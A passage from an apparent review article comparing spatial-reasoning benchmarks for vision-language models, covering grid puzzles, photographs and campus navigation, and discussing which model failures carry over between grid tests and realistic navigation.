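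The researchers looked more closely at a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 180 easier puzzles. It copied 97.2% of the boards exactly, and when given a correct layout as text, it predicted all four requested future states 91.3% of the time. But only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. In 175 of the 417 failures the researchers followed up, the model's next layout removed the fault it had just seen, but 132 of those 175 layouts failed somewhere else. With the same budget of 40,000 tokens, showing the model its failure worked no better than having it start from scratch.

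In those puzzles, the program reports failure to the model, whereas in *CoSPlan* (Grover, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) the model has to find the mistake itself. It receives a starting picture, a goal picture and a list of actions already taken, one of which is wrong, such as a diagonal move into a forbidden cell. The model has to name the wrong action and choose the continuation that corrects it. The tasks include mazes, stacked blocks and photographs of real objects to rearrange. With plain prompting, the models scored close to random guessing.

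The photograph set is the smallest of these, with 350 items compared with 5,000 mazes, and its errors differ in kind. Some involve breaking one object with another, which a model could spot from the wording alone. Comparing the photographs with the mazes would require errors that are equally hard to find without the picture.

### Photographs

*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, one of the first benchmarks to combine mazes and grids with photographs. It has four tasks: a map of named places, a maze, a 5×5 grid of animals, and photographs with captions of more than 1,000 words on average. In the maze task, the route is already drawn and the model has to count its turns. The model gets each item as text, a picture, or both.

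Most open models of the time did little better than chance when given only pictures. Some did better when the researchers removed the picture and left the text, including LLaVA-1.6-34B, which gained 20 points on the animal grid.

On the three drawn tasks, adding the text to the picture raised accuracy by 7 points on average, and on the photographs by 30. Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that the gap between seeing and reading is more pronounced on natural images. That is a risky reading of the numbers, which for the photographs look like this:

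| Photographs, 2024 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Picture only (six models) | 40 |
| Picture and caption (the same six models) | 70 |
| Caption only (four text models) | 81 |

The researchers note that accuracy was higher on the photographs than on the drawn tasks for all three kinds of input, including pictures alone. The captions were so useful that they widened the gap, so its size is weak evidence of how hard the photographs were to see. The photograph questions also differed from the grid questions, and there were few of them. All the published scores for the photographs are consistent with a set of 155 questions.

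Later benchmarks used more realistic pictures, and models still scored low. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on synthetic and real images, and on average they did about as well as random guessing. *SpatiaLab* (2026) contains 1,400 questions about realistic scenes. When models had to answer in their own words, the best one, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%. People scored only 64.9%, so some of the shortfall from 100% must come from the questions or the grading.

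### Do grid scores predict navigation?

No study seems to have tested the same models on a grid benchmark and in realistic navigation and reported how well the grid scores predict the navigation scores.

The closest evidence comes from *Lost on Campus*, which has no grid. Zheng and colleagues reconstructed 15 outdoor areas of a university campus in 3D from video. The model gets a picture of a goal 5 to 25 m away and sees the views ahead, left and right. It moves in steps of 1 m, turns by 15° or 45°, and must give a stop command when it arrives. The eight models tested on this task also answered 6,000 questions about the scenes, such as which of several pictures shows the view after a series of moves.

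The ranking on the questions broadly matched the ranking in navigation. Gemini 3 Flash came first in both, with 63.1% of the questions right and 49.6% of the trips ending within 5 m of the goal. InternVL3.5-8B came last in both, with 41.5% and 13.7%. But general ability could explain the match, and eight models are too few to rule that out. The questions also come from the same campus and the models' own trips there, so they are far closer to the navigation task than a grid-world test is.

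Three of the eight models also took GridProbe's tests, which allows a rough comparison:

| 2026 | GridProbe: marked cells located in pictures (%) | Campus: stopped within 5 m (%) | Campus: stopped within 2.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 | 28.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 | 25.5 | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 | 13.7 | 5.3 |

The models rank in the same order at 5 m, which would happen by chance one time in six, but in a different order at 2.5 m. GridProbe's solving scores can't be used to rank these models, because none of them solved 1% of the Sokoban levels from pictures. MazeBench can't be used to compare rankings either, because Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that both Rodríguez Salgado and Zheng and colleagues tested.

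One training result hints that the link may be weak. The model in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) was trained on questions about spatial layouts and then tested on EmbodiedBench, a separate benchmark in which an agent has to find objects in a simulator. It scored 0% on the tasks that required common sense and on those with complex instructions. The paper attributes this to poor understanding of the instructions, and adding a language model to interpret them raised the scores to 15.0% and 6.7% respectively. These scores are still low, so other causes, including poor navigation, may also contribute.

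### Failures that carry over and failures that don't

Models lose track of their own position in both settings, which limits how much a correct plan helps them. On GridProbe's boards, printed row and column numbers tripled Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's success on interactive Sokoban. On the campus, Zheng and colleagues found that an overhead map raised Qwen3.5-27B's success within 5 m by 4 points. The gain was 10 points when they also gave it the exact position of the goal, its own position and its heading. On a harder set of 255 longer trips, drawing the whole route on the map raised the number completed from 10 to 21.

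Some models also fail to detect that they have reached the goal. InternVL3.5-8B came within 5 m of the goal on 48.6% of its campus trips but stopped there on only 13.7%. The LatentUM paper described the same fault in frozen-lake tasks.

Models also still have trouble giving locations as coordinates. In *NaviTrace* (2025), a model has to draw a walking or driving path on an image as a list of points. OpenAI's o3 often described the right path in words and then gave points that didn't follow it. Li and colleagues' models also lost accuracy when they had to write out the positions of the holes on a lake.

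Other failures depend on the grid itself. A model may miscount identical cells, mistake a blank margin for an extra row, or fail to tell apart the cells of a flat-coloured board without lines. These errors don't arise in photographs, which have no rows of uniform squares. They can remove most of a model's score on a grid test, so a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't find its way around a room.

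The reverse problem is harder to fix, because some failures never appear on a board seen from above. Models misjudge which way an object faces, fail to recognise a place from another side, stop exploring too early, and struggle to judge whether a move has brought them closer to the goal. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B propose several sequences of moves at each step and showed it the view that each would lead to. When the model chose among them, its success within 5 m rose by 4.7 points. When a program chose the one that ended nearest the goal, success rose by 38.7 points, so the model had often suggested good moves but failed to choose them.
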